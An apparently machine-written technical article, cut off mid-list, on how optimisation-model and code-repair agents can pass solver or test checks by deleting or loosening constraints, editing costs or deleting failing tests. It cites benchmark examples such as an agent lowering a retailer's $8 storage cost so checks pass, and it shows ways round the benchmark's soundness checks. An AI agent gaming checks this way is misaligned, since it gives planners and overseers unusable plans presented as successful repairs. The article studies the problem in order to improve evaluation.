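# Constraint deletion and feasibility gaming by optimisation and code-repair agents

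## Infeasible models and the agents that repair them

Constraint deletion means removing a condition from an optimisation model, or loosening it until it no longer restricts anything. It gives an AI agent an easy way to "repair" a model that has no solution. Once the condition is gone, the solver finds an answer and the agent's work passes the usual check, even if nobody could act on that answer. Coding agents have a similar opportunity when a test suite judges their work.

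Much of the direct evidence comes from two 2026 papers by Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, who work in operations research, the field that applies mathematics to planning decisions. *ORLoopBench* provides 5,362 broken models for testing repair agents. *OptiRepair* covers 976 supply-chain planning problems and also tests whether the repaired plan makes business sense.

### Linear programs and what a solver reports

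An optimisation model describes a decision in mathematics. It has variables (the quantities someone must choose), constraints (the conditions the choice must meet) and an objective (the quantity to make as small or as large as possible). Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, write the general form as

$$\text{minimise } f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to } g_i(\mathbf{x}) \le 0, \;\; h_j(\mathbf{x}) = 0,$$

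where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of variables, $f$ is the objective, and the $g_i$ and $h_j$ are the inequality and equality constraints. In a linear program all of these functions are linear: each variable may be multiplied by a constant and added to the others, but never multiplied by another variable. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to take whole-number values. The survey's worked example is of this kind. A power company decides which generating units to switch on over five hours, each unit is either on or off, and the model minimises running and start-up costs while meeting each hour's demand.

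A solver is a program that searches for the best solution to such a model and returns a status code along with any solution it finds. Ao and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi. According to its manual page, *Optimization Status Codes*, OPTIMAL means that the solver found a best solution, within small numerical tolerances, and INFEASIBLE means that it proved that no solution satisfies all the constraints. A third status, unbounded, means that the objective can improve without limit. Sometimes the solver's preliminary simplifications leave it unable to distinguish an infeasible model from an unbounded one, and Gurobi then advises users to switch off one setting and solve again.

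These statements are strong, but they apply only to the model as written. A solver can report OPTIMAL for a model that has the wrong demand figures, or that omits a rule the business must obey, as readily as for a correct one. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that writes optimisation models from plain-language requests, concedes that all such tools have this limitation.

### Locating the conflict

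*ORLoopBench* includes a small production plan that shows what infeasibility looks like. A factory makes three products in quantities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, under four constraints:

- total output: $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 100$
- minimum for the first product: $x_1 \ge 60$
- minimum for the second product: $x_2 \ge 50$
- minimum for the third product: $x_3 \ge 0$

The minimums add up to 110 and the factory can make only 100, so no plan works. The useful diagnostic here is the irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that conflict but stop conflicting if any one of them is removed. In the example, the IIS contains the total and the first two minimums, but not the third. Removing any one of the constraints in the IIS makes a plan possible.

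*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines a constraint as the set of value assignments that it allows. Under this definition, a system of constraints is infeasible when no assignment is in all of the sets, and an IIS is an infeasible subset of the constraints whose proper subsets are all feasible.

An IIS shows which constraints conflict, but not which one is wrong. The benchmark's answer key lowers the second minimum from 50 to 40, but lowering the first to 50 or raising the total to 110 would also resolve the conflict. Ao and colleagues make the same point about supply chains. If an IIS pairs an inventory equation with a capacity limit, the error may be an understated capacity, an overstated demand or a wrong delivery time, and each calls for a different repair. A larger IIS has more candidates for repair, and in the supply-chain problems the average IIS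 contains 12.3 constraints.

An infeasible model may have several IISs, and the one Gurobi returns need not be the smallest, according to the manual page for *GRBModel.ComputeIIS()*. Irreducible means only that every member of the set is needed for the conflict. The appendix of *ORLoopBench* therefore overstates in claiming that its solver setting produces the smallest possible IIS. Because there may be several IISs, an agent may resolve the conflict it was shown and then find another. The agents in *ORLoopBench* also receive the IIS as a list of constraint names, so the list can omit the real fault if that fault is a limit set directly on a variable.

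A solver treats fixed limits and negotiable requirements alike, as inequalities, unless a person marks which ones are fixed. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* describes a planner who can make at most 10 units of a product today while two customers require 8 and 5. The planner cannot change today's production limit but can buy extra units from a supplier, delay an order or pay a penalty for the shortfall, so a practical remedy would relax the demand constraints.

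Solvers have offered automatic repair since long before language models. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method. The solver adds a slack variable to each constraint to measure how far a solution violates it, and penalises slack in the objective. The result, called a relaxation, loosens constraints by stated amounts and keeps the total change small. In the factory example the smallest total change is 10 units, but equal penalties give no basis for choosing which constraint to loosen. The paper similarly criticises most existing tools, including those built on language models, for seeking the smallest adjustment and often overlooking the user's preferences and the optimisation model's purpose.

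### Two places for a cost

Money can enter a model through the objective or through a constraint. Suppose that the three products cost \$2, \$3 and \$1 a unit, and that the second minimum is now the corrected 40. If the model minimises cost, the solver returns 60 units of the first product and 40 of the second, for \$240. Cost here only ranks the plans, and no plan is too expensive to be allowed. Management might also set a budget:

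$$2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 \le 230.$$

This is a constraint, and it makes the model infeasible again, because the cheapest plan costs \$240.

An agent can tamper with the constraints or the objective. If it deletes the budget constraint, the status changes from INFEASIBLE to OPTIMAL and the plan overspends by \$10. If it lowers the second product's cost in the objective from \$3 to \$2, the set of permitted plans does not change, so the edit cannot cure infeasibility. It can change which plan ranks best and the total the solver prints. In this case, the plan stays the same and the printed total drops to \$200, but the factory still spends \$240.

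*OptiRepair* warns that a single model trained on both feasibility and business sense "can restore feasibility by deleting cost constraints". The phrase is loose, because in the paper's printed formulation the costs of holding stock and of late delivery are all in the objective, and the constraints concern inventory, capacity and demand. The danger is still real for any company that includes a budget constraint in its model. The same paper also contains an example of tampering with the objective. In a sample transcript, the agent changes a retailer's storage cost from \$8 to \$3 a unit, and the solver's total falls from 12,487.3 to 11,832.1. The paper presents this as a successful repair, but unless the \$8 was a mistake, the actual cost of storing goods at the retailer has not changed.

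### The repair loop

Both benchmarks put a language model in a loop with the solver. At each step the agent receives a plain-language description of the problem, the optimisation model's current code, the solver's status, the current IIS and a record of its earlier steps. It then chooses an action, and the solver runs again on the changed model, recomputing the IIS if the model is still infeasible. The loop ends when the status is OPTIMAL or the agent reaches the step limit, which is 50 in *ORLoopBench* and 20 in the feasibility phase of *OptiRepair*.

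Some actions only gather information, such as asking for the IIS or for how close a constraint is to its limit. Others edit the model. In *ORLoopBench* there are three of these:

| Action | Effect | On the second minimum, $x_2 \ge 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relax | changes the constraint's limit by a stated amount | $x_2 \ge 40$ |
| Drop | removes the constraint | no minimum at all |
| Rewrite | replaces the constraint with a new expression | anything the agent writes |

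*OptiRepair* also lets agents relax or drop constraints, and it adds direct edits to limits, variable bounds and objective coefficients. Dropping a constraint is therefore a listed, legitimate action in both settings.

In one run on the factory example, a model trained by trial and error took two steps. It retrieved the IIS and then relaxed the second minimum to 40. In another run, an earlier version trained only to imitate successful repairs took five steps. It relaxed the first minimum without success, then relaxed the total, which changed the status but worsened the objective, and relaxed the second minimum last.

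Both benchmarks introduce faults deliberately, so the correct repair is known. A program called a saboteur corrupts a working model, then confirms that the solver finds it infeasible and that undoing the change restores a solution. One type of fault in *OptiRepair* instead leaves the model solvable but distorts its costs. In practice, a planner with a broken model has no known correct repair to check against.

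Other tools use a cruder loop. *ORPilot* feeds the infeasible status back to the language model, asks it to revise the whole optimisation model, and tries again. More can change this way, since the agent may rewrite the objective and every constraint at once.

### Reward

In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training just mentioned, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. In *OptiRepair*, the repair model makes eight attempts per problem, and training compares each attempt's score with those of the other seven. The solver checks each attempt, so nobody has to mark them by hand.

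Training of this kind can separate two attempts only if their scores differ. In both papers, the feasibility part of the reward is +100 for OPTIMAL and −50 otherwise. On that part alone, an attempt that lowers the second minimum to 40 and one that drops it altogether both score +100. For this reason, Ao and colleagues add further terms, including one for naming the right constraints. A model can also delete a constraint without special training. Most of the models in the two benchmarks are general-purpose commercial ones that receive the problem and the list of actions.

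### The parallel with code repair

In software, the test suite takes the place of the solver. A unit test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. An agent reads the failing tests, edits the program and runs the tests again. The repair usually counts as a success if the tests pass.

Ao and colleagues point out that tests sample a program's behaviour, while a solver certifies its result. Five tests of a function that computes shipping charges check five parcels, and the function may still misprice a sixth. When a solver returns INFEASIBLE, it has proved that every possible plan violates at least one constraint.

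That makes the solver the better judge of feasibility, but not of repairs, where it is arguably worse than a test suite in one respect. The expected outputs in a test suite record something of what the programmer wanted, and they usually sit in a separate file from the program under repair. In an optimisation model, the constraints record what the organisation wants, and the agent edits those constraints. The solver then checks only whether the edited model is feasible. *ORLoopBench* acknowledges this limit when it sets aside models that are feasible but wrong. Detecting such a model requires a reference from outside it, such as a known solution or a specification.

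Code-repair agents can also delete constraints. Suppose a program rejects any order above a customer's credit limit, and a bug in this rule makes a test fail. An agent can delete the rule rather than fix it, and every test will pass if none covers orders above the limit. If the agent can also edit the test file, it can delete the failing test instead.

### Feasibility gaming

Feasibility gaming means passing a feasibility check by changing the problem instead of solving it. In the factory example, suppose the second minimum stands for a contract, and the customer would accept 40 units but not fewer. If an agent deletes that constraint, the conflict disappears and the solver returns OPTIMAL. With the costs assumed above, the cheapest plan is now to make 60 units of the first product and none of the second, for \$120, so the customer receives nothing.

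The term describes this result without assuming intent. One agent might drop the minimum because it mistook it for a duplicate, another because its training rewarded reaching OPTIMAL by any means. Either way, the edited model and the broken contract are the same. Solver logs and lists of actions show what an agent did to a model but are poor evidence of why.

Deleting a constraint is sometimes the correct repair. In one type of fault in *OptiRepair*, the saboteur adds a minimum order that the factory could never supply, and the agent should remove it. Deletion counts as gaming when the constraint was part of the problem the organisation wanted solved.

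*ORPilot* separates infeasibility caused by a modelling mistake, where another attempt makes sense, from infeasibility caused by user requirements that contradict each other. In the second case no faithful model has a solution, and the agent should stop and tell the user. Neither benchmark contains this case. Both benchmarks give every broken model a known fix, and they let an agent submit a model but not report that the requirements conflict. An agent that brings the habit of always submitting a fix to a real planning department may meet a budget and a contract that cannot both hold. It can then reach OPTIMAL only by giving up one of them on someone else's behalf.

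## How deleting a constraint makes the check pass, and why the answer is unsound

Deleting constraints almost always changes an infeasible model's status to OPTIMAL, whether or not the deleted constraints contained the mistake. Some of the resulting plans look right with the current figures and go wrong only when those figures change.

### Fewer constraints, more plans

Let $C$ be the list of constraints and $S_c$ the set of plans that constraint $c$ allows. The feasible set contains the plans that lie in every one of these sets:

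$$F(C) = \bigcap_{c \in C} S_c.$$

Suppose an agent deletes a group of constraints $D$. Plans now have fewer conditions to meet, so every plan that was feasible before is still feasible, and others may join them:

$$F(C) \subseteq F(C \setminus D).$$

In an infeasible model $F(C)$ is empty, and deleting $D$ lets in at least one plan if $D$ contains at least one constraint from every IIS. If the remaining constraints still conflicted, removing them one at a time for as long as the conflict survived would leave an IIS made up entirely of constraints the agent kept. No such IIS exists, because the agent removed a member of every one.

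The agent can delete one constraint from the IIS it has, solve again, and repeat if another IIS appears, so it does not need a list of all the IISs. The process must end because each deletion leaves fewer constraints. *OptiChat* (2025), which describes a chat tool for people who use optimisation models, gives this repeated removal as one of two ways to restore feasibility. The other is to add slack variables. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026), the first version of *ORLoopBench*, reports an average of 9.9 constraints per problem. On a typical problem, an agent that only deleted constraints would run out of them long before the 50-step limit.

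Deleting a constraint can fail to make the check pass in two cases. If a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, deleting other constraints does not help. And a model that maximises profit may become unbounded if its capacity limit is deleted. The second case cannot occur in *OptiRepair*, where Ao and colleagues minimise costs that never fall below zero.

Deletion also restores feasibility at least as often as relaxation, because any plan that satisfies a loosened constraint is still allowed when the constraint is gone. In *Solver-in-the-Loop*, Ao and colleagues assume the opposite in a simulator for training agents without a solver, where relaxing the key constraint gives OPTIMAL 90% of the time and dropping it only 70%. A real solver would show such a gap only if deletions often made the model unbounded.

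The same reasoning applies to cost. The minimum over a larger set of plans cannot be higher than the minimum over a smaller one, so in a minimisation

$$\min_{x \in F(C \setminus D)} f(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \in F(C)} f(x).$$

An infeasible model has no minimum cost, so we compare the edited model with the correct one. If the agent deletes the faulty constraint, the result is the correct model with one constraint missing, and its minimum cost cannot exceed the correct minimum. If the agent deletes a sound constraint and leaves the faulty one in place, the fault may still raise the cost, so the minimum could be higher than the correct one. Even then, the edited model often looks cheaper, because constraints such as customer orders and capacity limits make a plan expensive.

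### A mistyped overtime budget

A factory must supply 110 units. Its regular shift can make 100 units at \$10 each, and overtime can add up to 50 units at \$16 each. Management allows \$600 for overtime, but someone types \$60. With $r$ regular units and $o$ overtime units, the model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } \quad & 10r + 16o \\
\text{subject to } \quad & r + o \ge 110 && \text{(demand)} \\
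& r \le 100 && \text{(regular capacity)} \\
& o \le 50 && \text{(overtime capacity)} \\
& 16o \le 60 && \text{(overtime budget)} \\
& r, o \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Sixty dollars buys 3.75 units of overtime, so the factory can make at most 103.75 units and the model is infeasible. The only IIS consists of demand, regular capacity and the budget. Deleting any one of these gives OPTIMAL, and so does correcting the typo:

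| Edit | Plan | Total cost | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the budget to \$600 | 100 regular, 10 overtime | \$1,160 | nothing |
| Drop demand | make nothing | \$0 | customers receive nothing |
| Drop regular capacity | 110 regular | \$1,100 | ten units more than the plant can make |
| Drop the budget | 100 regular, 10 overtime | \$1,160 | nothing today, but overtime spending has no limit |

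The correct repair is tied for the highest cost. A manager who saw only the status and the total cost would have reason to prefer one of the two unusable plans.

Dropping the budget constraint is harder to catch, because the plan is correct. The budget of \$600 covers 37.5 units of overtime, so the correct model has a solution for any demand up to 137.5. At a demand of 145, the correct model is infeasible, so the planner learns that the orders and the budget conflict. Without the budget constraint, the model returns OPTIMAL at 145, with 45 units of overtime costing \$720.

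Companies solve the same model repeatedly, and a missing rule does its damage in the later runs. *ORPilot* stores a finished model in a form that it can solve again on new data without calling the language model. It gives the example of a user asking what happens if demand rises by 20%. In the factory, that rise means 132 units and \$512 of overtime, which is still within the budget. The overspending starts only when demand has risen by more than 25%, which may be months after the repair.

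Comparing objective values catches some of these deletions. In *Solver-in-the-Loop*, Ao and colleagues score a repair by how well it preserves the original model's best objective value:

$$1 - \frac{|\text{change in objective}|}{|\text{original objective}|}.$$

An OPTIMAL model counts as a full success if it scores above 0.95 and a partial success if it scores between 0.8 and 0.95. Deleting the demand constraint scores 0 and fails. Deleting the regular capacity constraint scores 0.948, a partial success, even though the plant cannot carry out the resulting plan. Deleting the budget constraint gets a perfect score of 1, a full success.

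An agent cannot infer the missing figure from today's plan either. With demand at 110, any budget of \$160 or more gives the same plan at the same cost, whether it is \$600, \$6,000 or unlimited. An agent that made the smallest possible relaxation would choose \$160, which is too low instead of too high. An order for one more unit would make the model infeasible again, although the factory would still have \$440 of its real overtime budget left.

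Solvers also delete constraints when they look for a conflict. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple method, the deletion filter, which removes each constraint in turn. If the model becomes feasible, that constraint is part of the conflict and the filter restores it. Otherwise the constraint stays out. In the factory, the filter discards the overtime capacity and restores the other three constraints, which form the IIS. A repair agent that submits as soon as a deletion gives OPTIMAL stops where the filter would restore the constraint.

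### Other edits with the same effect

An agent can get the same result by loosening a constraint instead of deleting it. Raising the factory's regular capacity from 100 units to 1,000, or even to 110, has the same effect on the plan as removing the limit, because the cheapest plan never uses more than 110. *OptiRepair*, by Ao and colleagues, warns of a relaxed capacity limit that lets one stage of a supply chain order ten times what it can physically handle. A loosened constraint keeps its name and place in the file, so a search for missing constraints would find nothing.

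Relaxing a demand constraint can leave customers short. In a worked example from *Solver-in-the-Loop*, suppliers can ship 100 units and customers need 115. A trained agent cuts one customer's minimum from 35 to 20, and the solver returns OPTIMAL. The example marks that minimum as the key constraint, so this is the intended repair. But the solver would also have returned OPTIMAL if the customer really had ordered 35, or if the agent had instead added 15 units of supply that didn't exist. Ao and colleagues credit the agent with knowing that demand is easier to adjust than capacity. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it cannot show whether this customer would accept 20.

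The slack variables of the standard repair can cancel a constraint while leaving its limit alone. Suppose the factory's demand constraint becomes

$$r + o + s \ge 110, \quad s \ge 0,$$

where $s$ is the number of units not delivered and each one adds a penalty of $p$ dollars to the objective. The other constraints stay as they are, including the mistyped budget. The plan then depends on the penalty:

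- If $p$ is zero, the cheapest plan is to make nothing, exactly as if the model had no demand constraint.
- The same is true for any penalty below \$10, because failing to deliver a unit is cheaper than making it.
- Between \$10 and \$16, the factory runs its regular shift and leaves 10 units undelivered.
- Above \$16, it also uses the 3.75 units of overtime that the mistyped budget allows, and leaves 6.25 units undelivered.

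With slack, the value of $s$ at least shows how far the plan falls short, but whoever adds the slack has to choose a sensible penalty. *OptArgus* (2026), which catalogues the mistakes language models make when writing optimisation models, includes slack on the wrong scale.

An agent can weaken a constraint by changing a coefficient, even if the constraint and its limit stay in place. If the agent changes the 16 in the budget constraint to 1, the constraint becomes $o \le 60$. Overtime capacity is already limited to 50, so the budget no longer restricts anything. If the agent instead counts each regular unit as 1.1 units towards demand, 100 units appear to satisfy an order for 110. The solver then reports a cost of \$1,000, but the customers are 10 units short.

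One coefficient that often needs adjusting is the "big M". When a model decides whether to open a site, modellers commonly write

$$\text{production} \le M y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the site is open and 0 if it is closed. If $M$ is too small it restricts open sites for no reason, and raising it is a proper repair. But $M$ can also be a real limit. In the facility-opening example in *ORPilot*, the number in that position is the site's production capacity, so raising it would give the site capacity that it does not have.

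Letting a whole-number variable take fractional values also enlarges the feasible set, and *OptArgus* lists this error too. Suppose the factory had to book overtime in whole shifts, each supplying 25 units and costing \$400, and its budget were \$300. No plan could then supply 110 units. If the model allowed fractions, the solver would book 0.4 of a shift for \$160.

A rewrite of the whole model can combine several of these changes, and it leaves no list of edits to review. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, 2026) describes a safeguard for a related task, in which an agent rewrites working models so that they solve faster. The agent tests each new version by checking its solution against the original model. If the rewrite has lost a constraint and the solution violates it, the test fails. This test does not work for repair, because no solution can satisfy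 an infeasible original, not even one from a correct repair.

### Loops that retry until the model is feasible

Many systems treat an INFEASIBLE status as an error to clear. *SemOPT* (2026), which presents a method for correcting optimisation models written by language models, classes both infeasibility and code that fails to run as syntactic errors. It uses "semantic error" for a model that runs and returns an objective value but misrepresents the problem. On this classification, an agent that deletes a real customer order to restore feasibility has replaced a syntactic error, which the solver reports, with a semantic error that the solver does not detect.

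*Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in unusual detail. Its system, EvoOR-Agent, builds workflows for writing and solving optimisation models, and a supplementary table lists 162 possible steps. After an INFEASIBLE status, the workflow can prompt a language model to identify the conflicting constraints, and can then prompt it to "rewrite the formulation logic to circumvent the identified strict infeasibility" or to adjust the big-M values. It then runs the new code and checks the status again.

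One of the listed steps checks that the new code differs substantially from the previous version, but no repair step checks that it still contains the same constraints. Repair ends once the result is OPTIMAL, and running out of attempts counts as a failure. The function that reads the answer returns an empty value both for an infeasible model and for output it cannot read.

The table shows which steps are available, not what happened in a particular run. A language model might respond to the word "circumvent" with a good correction. Huang and colleagues also score the final objective value against a known answer, which would expose many bad rewrites. A company with a new problem has no known answer, so it would have to rely on the loop's own checks.

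*EngiAgent* (2026) describes a system for engineering problems that also treats infeasibility as a possible sign of misreading the problem. When the solver finds no solution to a power-network model, the system starts a step called "semantic interpretation correction". The constraint is the balance of power at each point in the network. This balance may well be written incorrectly in the model, but a real grid has to obey it.

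*ORPilot* acknowledges a weakness in its loop, which starts only after an error or an infeasible or unbounded status. On three academic benchmarks, most of its failures were models that solved but gave the wrong objective value, so the loop never started. When the user's requirements contradict each other, *ORPilot* predicts that the loop will use up its attempts and report failure, because "No reformulation of the model will yield a feasible solution". This is true only of faithful reformulations. By the enlargement argument, an unfaithful one that solves nearly always exists, and the loop would accept it.

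More attempts make this outcome more likely. Suppose the requirements really do conflict, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of losing a constraint that matters and becoming feasible. Every faithful rewrite comes back INFEASIBLE, so the loop rejects it and tries again. The chance that the loop has accepted an unfaithful model within 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The 5% is only an illustration, and real attempts are not independent. But on a problem like this, every model the loop accepts is wrong. A coding agent that retries until its tests pass is subject to the same kind of selection when the tests cannot all be satisfied honestly.

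Contradictory requirements turn up even in standard benchmarks. *ASTOR* (2026) corrects the answer keys of several benchmarks, including NLP4LP, a set of plain-language problems that *ORPilot* and EvoOR-Agent use for testing. For at least eight NLP4LP problems, it changes the recorded answer from optimal, with no objective value, to infeasible. In one, the required advertising costs more than the budget, and in another, the required production needs more labour than is available. A loop that accepts only feasible models cannot answer such a problem correctly.

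Retrying is useful when the conflict comes from a modelling mistake. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) pairs a language model that writes optimisation models with another that criticises them. In one problem, the writer required flows to balance exactly. The critic flagged this as impossible because the total surplus was 674 and the total deficit only 398. The writer then switched to inequalities and reached the correct answer. Loosening the constraint was right because the problem allowed leftovers. In another problem, the writer had dropped one of two protein limits, and the critic found the omission by comparing the optimisation model with the problem statement.

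Some systems allow the loop to end with INFEASIBLE. *ORThought* (2025), which covers logistics problems, stops when the code runs and the solver returns a status of optimal, infeasible or unbounded. It also bases each code repair on the mathematical model from an earlier stage, so that repairs stay consistent with that model. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) likewise treats a valid infeasible status as a result, not as evidence that the model is unfaithful. It permits at most one new model, one refinement of that model and one code repair.

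Stopping at INFEASIBLE also has a drawback, because a real conflict and a typo produce the same status. If the mistyped \$60 were already in the mathematical model, the loop in *ORThought* would stop and report that the factory cannot meet its orders, and someone would still have to notice the missing zero.

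## First view: write down what a sound answer is and check for it

In *OptiRepair*, Ao and colleagues argue that AI agents return unusable plans because nobody has written down for them what a sound plan looks like. The gap between AI output and expert judgement, they write, "is not a capability problem; it is a specification problem". An experienced analyst would reject a plan that piles up stock in the most expensive building, but from habit rather than a written rule. Ao and colleagues propose turning each such rule into a test that a program can run on the solver's answer, which they call the higher-return investment for companies that bring AI into their planning.

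Their main evidence is that about one in four of the repairs that general-purpose models brought to OPTIMAL failed the tests. That figure probably overstates how poor the models' judgement is, because three of the 22 models did badly by not following the required answer format. The other 19 failed about 13% of the time on average.

The paper also lacks the comparison that would best support the claim. Every configuration it reports includes the tests, so we can't tell how much they improved the repairs. Capability clearly matters too, since replacing the trained model that responds to the tests with a general-purpose one, while keeping the same tests, lowered the share of sound repairs by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper's advice is also inconsistent. After this experiment, it tells companies that skill in restoring feasibility brings the higher return, but its conclusion says that specification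 does.

### The task

Each of the 976 problems describes a supply chain with two to five stages, from a factory at one end to a retailer at the other, over 12 to 24 periods. Each stage orders goods from its neighbour upstream and receives them one to three periods later. The model chooses the orders that minimise

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\left(h_n I_{n,t} + b_n B_{n,t}\right),$$

where $I_{n,t}$ is the stock that stage $n$ holds at the end of period $t$, and $B_{n,t}$ is its backorders, the units it owes but has not yet delivered. The costs per unit and period are $h_n$ for holding stock and $b_n$ for backorders. The main constraints make stock balance from one period to the next, limit each stage's orders to its capacity, and pass each stage's orders upstream as the next stage's demand.

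Backorders make such a model hard to break. If too few goods arrive, the shortfall becomes a backorder, which costs money but violates nothing. The saboteur therefore first adds caps on backorders and on the factory's supply, based on the original model's best plan, and then introduces one of ten faults:

| Fault | What the saboteur does |
|---|---|
| Inflated demand | adds 3 to 6 times mean demand to the orders that reach one stage |
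| Lead time error | removes arriving goods from one stage's stock equations |
| Impossible balance | forces a stage's net stock below the lowest achievable level |
| Capacity too low | cuts the retailer's order limit to 2–10% of mean demand |
| Wrong cost | raises an upstream holding cost to 1.5–3 times the downstream one |
| Forced order growth | makes a stage order more than its downstream neighbour did, beyond what capacity allows |
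| Wrong coefficient | counts only 5–20% of the goods that arrive |
| Wrong sign | passes orders upstream as negative demand |
| Conflicting minimum order | makes the factory order more than it can get |
| Wrong period | shifts orders to the wrong period and adds 2 to 4 times mean demand |

Every fault except the wrong-cost one makes the model infeasible. Ao and colleagues use 692 of the problems for training and 284 for testing, and no supply chain appears in both groups.

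The known fix for each problem returns OPTIMAL and passes the soundness checks that apply to it. Ao and colleagues discard any problem whose known fix fails a check. This keeps the benchmark consistent, but it also means the results don't measure how often the checks would reject a good repair in a real company.

### Five soundness checks

In a simple supply chain, the best policy is to keep topping up each stage to a target level, so its stock should stay fairly steady. The stable-inventory check rejects a plan if, at any stage,

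$$\frac{\operatorname{Std}(I_{n,t})}{\operatorname{Mean}(I_{n,t})} > 2.0.$$

This check is meant to catch repairs that leave stock swinging between excess and zero. The threshold is loose enough that a stage holding the same stock in 4 of 16 periods and none in the other 12 scores 1.73 and passes.

The check on order variance concerns the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. For each stage above the retailer, with $x_{n,t}$ for its orders and $d_t$ for customer demand, a plan fails if

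$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x_{n,t})}{\operatorname{Var}(d_t)} > 3.0.$$

If customers alternate between 90 and 110 units and the factory alternates between 80 and 120, the ratio is 4 and the plan fails. But in one of the benchmark's three demand patterns, customers buy the same amount in every period, so demand has zero variance and the formula divides by zero.

The inventory-allocation check looks for stock in the wrong place. With $\bar I_n$ for a stage's average stock and $\bar d$ for mean demand, it rejects a plan if

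$$\bar I_1 > 0.25\,\bar d \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n \ge 2} \bar I_n \approx 0,$$

so that the retailer holds a meaningful amount while every other stage holds almost nothing. Distorted storage costs can produce such a plan, because the solver puts the goods wherever storage looks cheap. The paper's discussion also mentions hoarding at upstream stages as a common violation, but this formula covers only hoarding at the retailer.

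Cost consistency requires that holding costs in the problem's specification not rise as one moves upstream, within a 1% tolerance, and that the holding and backorder costs in the repaired model's objective equal those in the specification. This should catch an agent that makes a plan look cheaper by changing these costs.

Finally, the order-smoothing check requires

$$\frac{\max_t |x_{n,t} - x_{n,t-1}|}{\operatorname{Mean}(x_{n,t})} < 5.0.$$

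A stage that buys four periods' supply every fourth period scores 4 and passes, while one that buys six periods' supply every sixth period scores 6 and fails. Such large jumps are costly because a plant has to keep changing over its production.

When a plan fails a check, the agent receives a plain-language description of the violated property and edits the model again. It gets up to three rounds. The repair counts as a failure if the rounds run out or if an edit makes the model infeasible again.

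### Which checks actually run

No problem in the benchmark is subject to all five checks. Ao and colleagues found that the saboteur's changes could make some checks fail even after a correct repair, so they turned those checks off for the affected fault types. The order-variance check applies to none of the ten types, and the order-smoothing check applies only to forced order growth. The checks for stable inventory, inventory allocation and cost consistency all apply to six types. Only the cost-consistency check applies to a wrong cost, a wrong coefficient or a wrong sign.

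As a result, for 107 of the 284 test problems, a repair that reaches OPTIMAL has to pass only one more check to be judged "rational". The checks can be chosen this way because the benchmark introduces the fault, so the fault is known in advance. A company with a broken model would have to guess the fault before judging the repair, or run all five checks, including those that Ao and colleagues found unreliable on correct repairs.

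The fixed thresholds would also cause trouble. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* covers 162 car models and estimates that production was on average 2.2 times as variable as sales, which is below the limit of 3. A table in Yao et al. lists a mean ratio of 20.64 for orders against sales in the daily data of a large Chinese supermarket chain. Real orders may not be sensible, and they respond to uncertainty that the benchmark leaves out, but a limit that is reasonable for a car maker could still reject nearly all of a supermarket's orders.

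### Deletions that pass

None of the five checks compares the repaired model's constraints with the specification. Cost consistency compares the prices, but no check compares the capacities, delivery times or links between stages.

Suppose the agent responds to the wrong-sign fault by deleting the affected links instead of correcting the sign. The status changes to OPTIMAL, but the upstream stage no longer has to supply what its neighbour orders, and the retailer can receive goods that nobody shipped. Because the agent has not touched the costs, the repair passes the only check that applies. Under the printed rules it counts as a rational recovery, just as a repair that restores the sign would.

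An agent can also exploit backorders, because none of the five formulas includes their quantity. With the wrong-coefficient fault, it can remove the caps on backorders without correcting the coefficient. The model then allows any shortfall, while at least 80% of each affected delivery is still missing from the stock equations. Cost consistency is again the only formula that applies, and the repair passes.

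The checks could even miss the tenfold over-ordering that Ao and colleagues warn about, because no formula compares orders with the true capacity. If every quantity in a plan grew tenfold, the stable-inventory and order-smoothing ratios would not change. The order-variance ratio would grow a hundredfold, but the benchmark never applies that check.

These examples follow from the rules as printed, and the paper doesn't count how often agents made such repairs. The obvious fix is to extend cost consistency to the constraints. This would be easy in the benchmark, because the specification contains the correct capacities and delivery times, but an agent with access to those figures could also repair the model by copying them. A company usually has contracts and budgets on file rather than a full specification, and somebody has to link each one to the constraint it supports and keep both up to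 date.

### The retailer's \$8

*OptiRepair*'s sample run models a three-stage supply chain over 16 periods. The retailer can order only 20 units per period, but demand averages 45. The agent relaxes this limit, and the solver returns OPTIMAL. The agent also lowers the retailer's storage cost from \$8 to \$3, an edit that a check for cost consistency should catch.

The checking program then flags that the retailer holds 45.2 units, while the warehouse, where storage costs only \$3, holds 12.3. The agent reasons that the retailer's cost "may be distorted" and changes it to match the warehouse's. All five checks then pass.

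This edit cannot have moved any stock from the retailer to the warehouse. Let $S$ be the retailer's stock summed over all periods and $K$ all the other costs in the plan before the edit, and let $S'$ and $K'$ be the same quantities afterwards. The edit changed only the objective, so both plans were feasible both times, and the solver chose the cheaper one each time:

$$8S + K \le 8S' + K', \qquad 3S' + K' \le 3S + K.$$

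Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $S' \ge S$, so the retailer holds at least as much as before. The objection goes away because the retailer's storage no longer looks expensive.

By the paper's own rule, the model's costs must match the specification. If the specification gives \$8 for the retailer, the edited model should have failed. There are at least three ways to explain the pass:

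- The \$8 was wrong and the specification said \$3. Nothing in the run supports this. The injected fault concerned capacity, as did the agent's only earlier edit, and a retailer with higher storage costs than a warehouse is what the check expects.
- The program never compared the costs. According to the paper, it does so only if the solver's model is available to it. Otherwise it checks only that the specified costs do not rise upstream, and \$8 followed by \$3 satisfies that.
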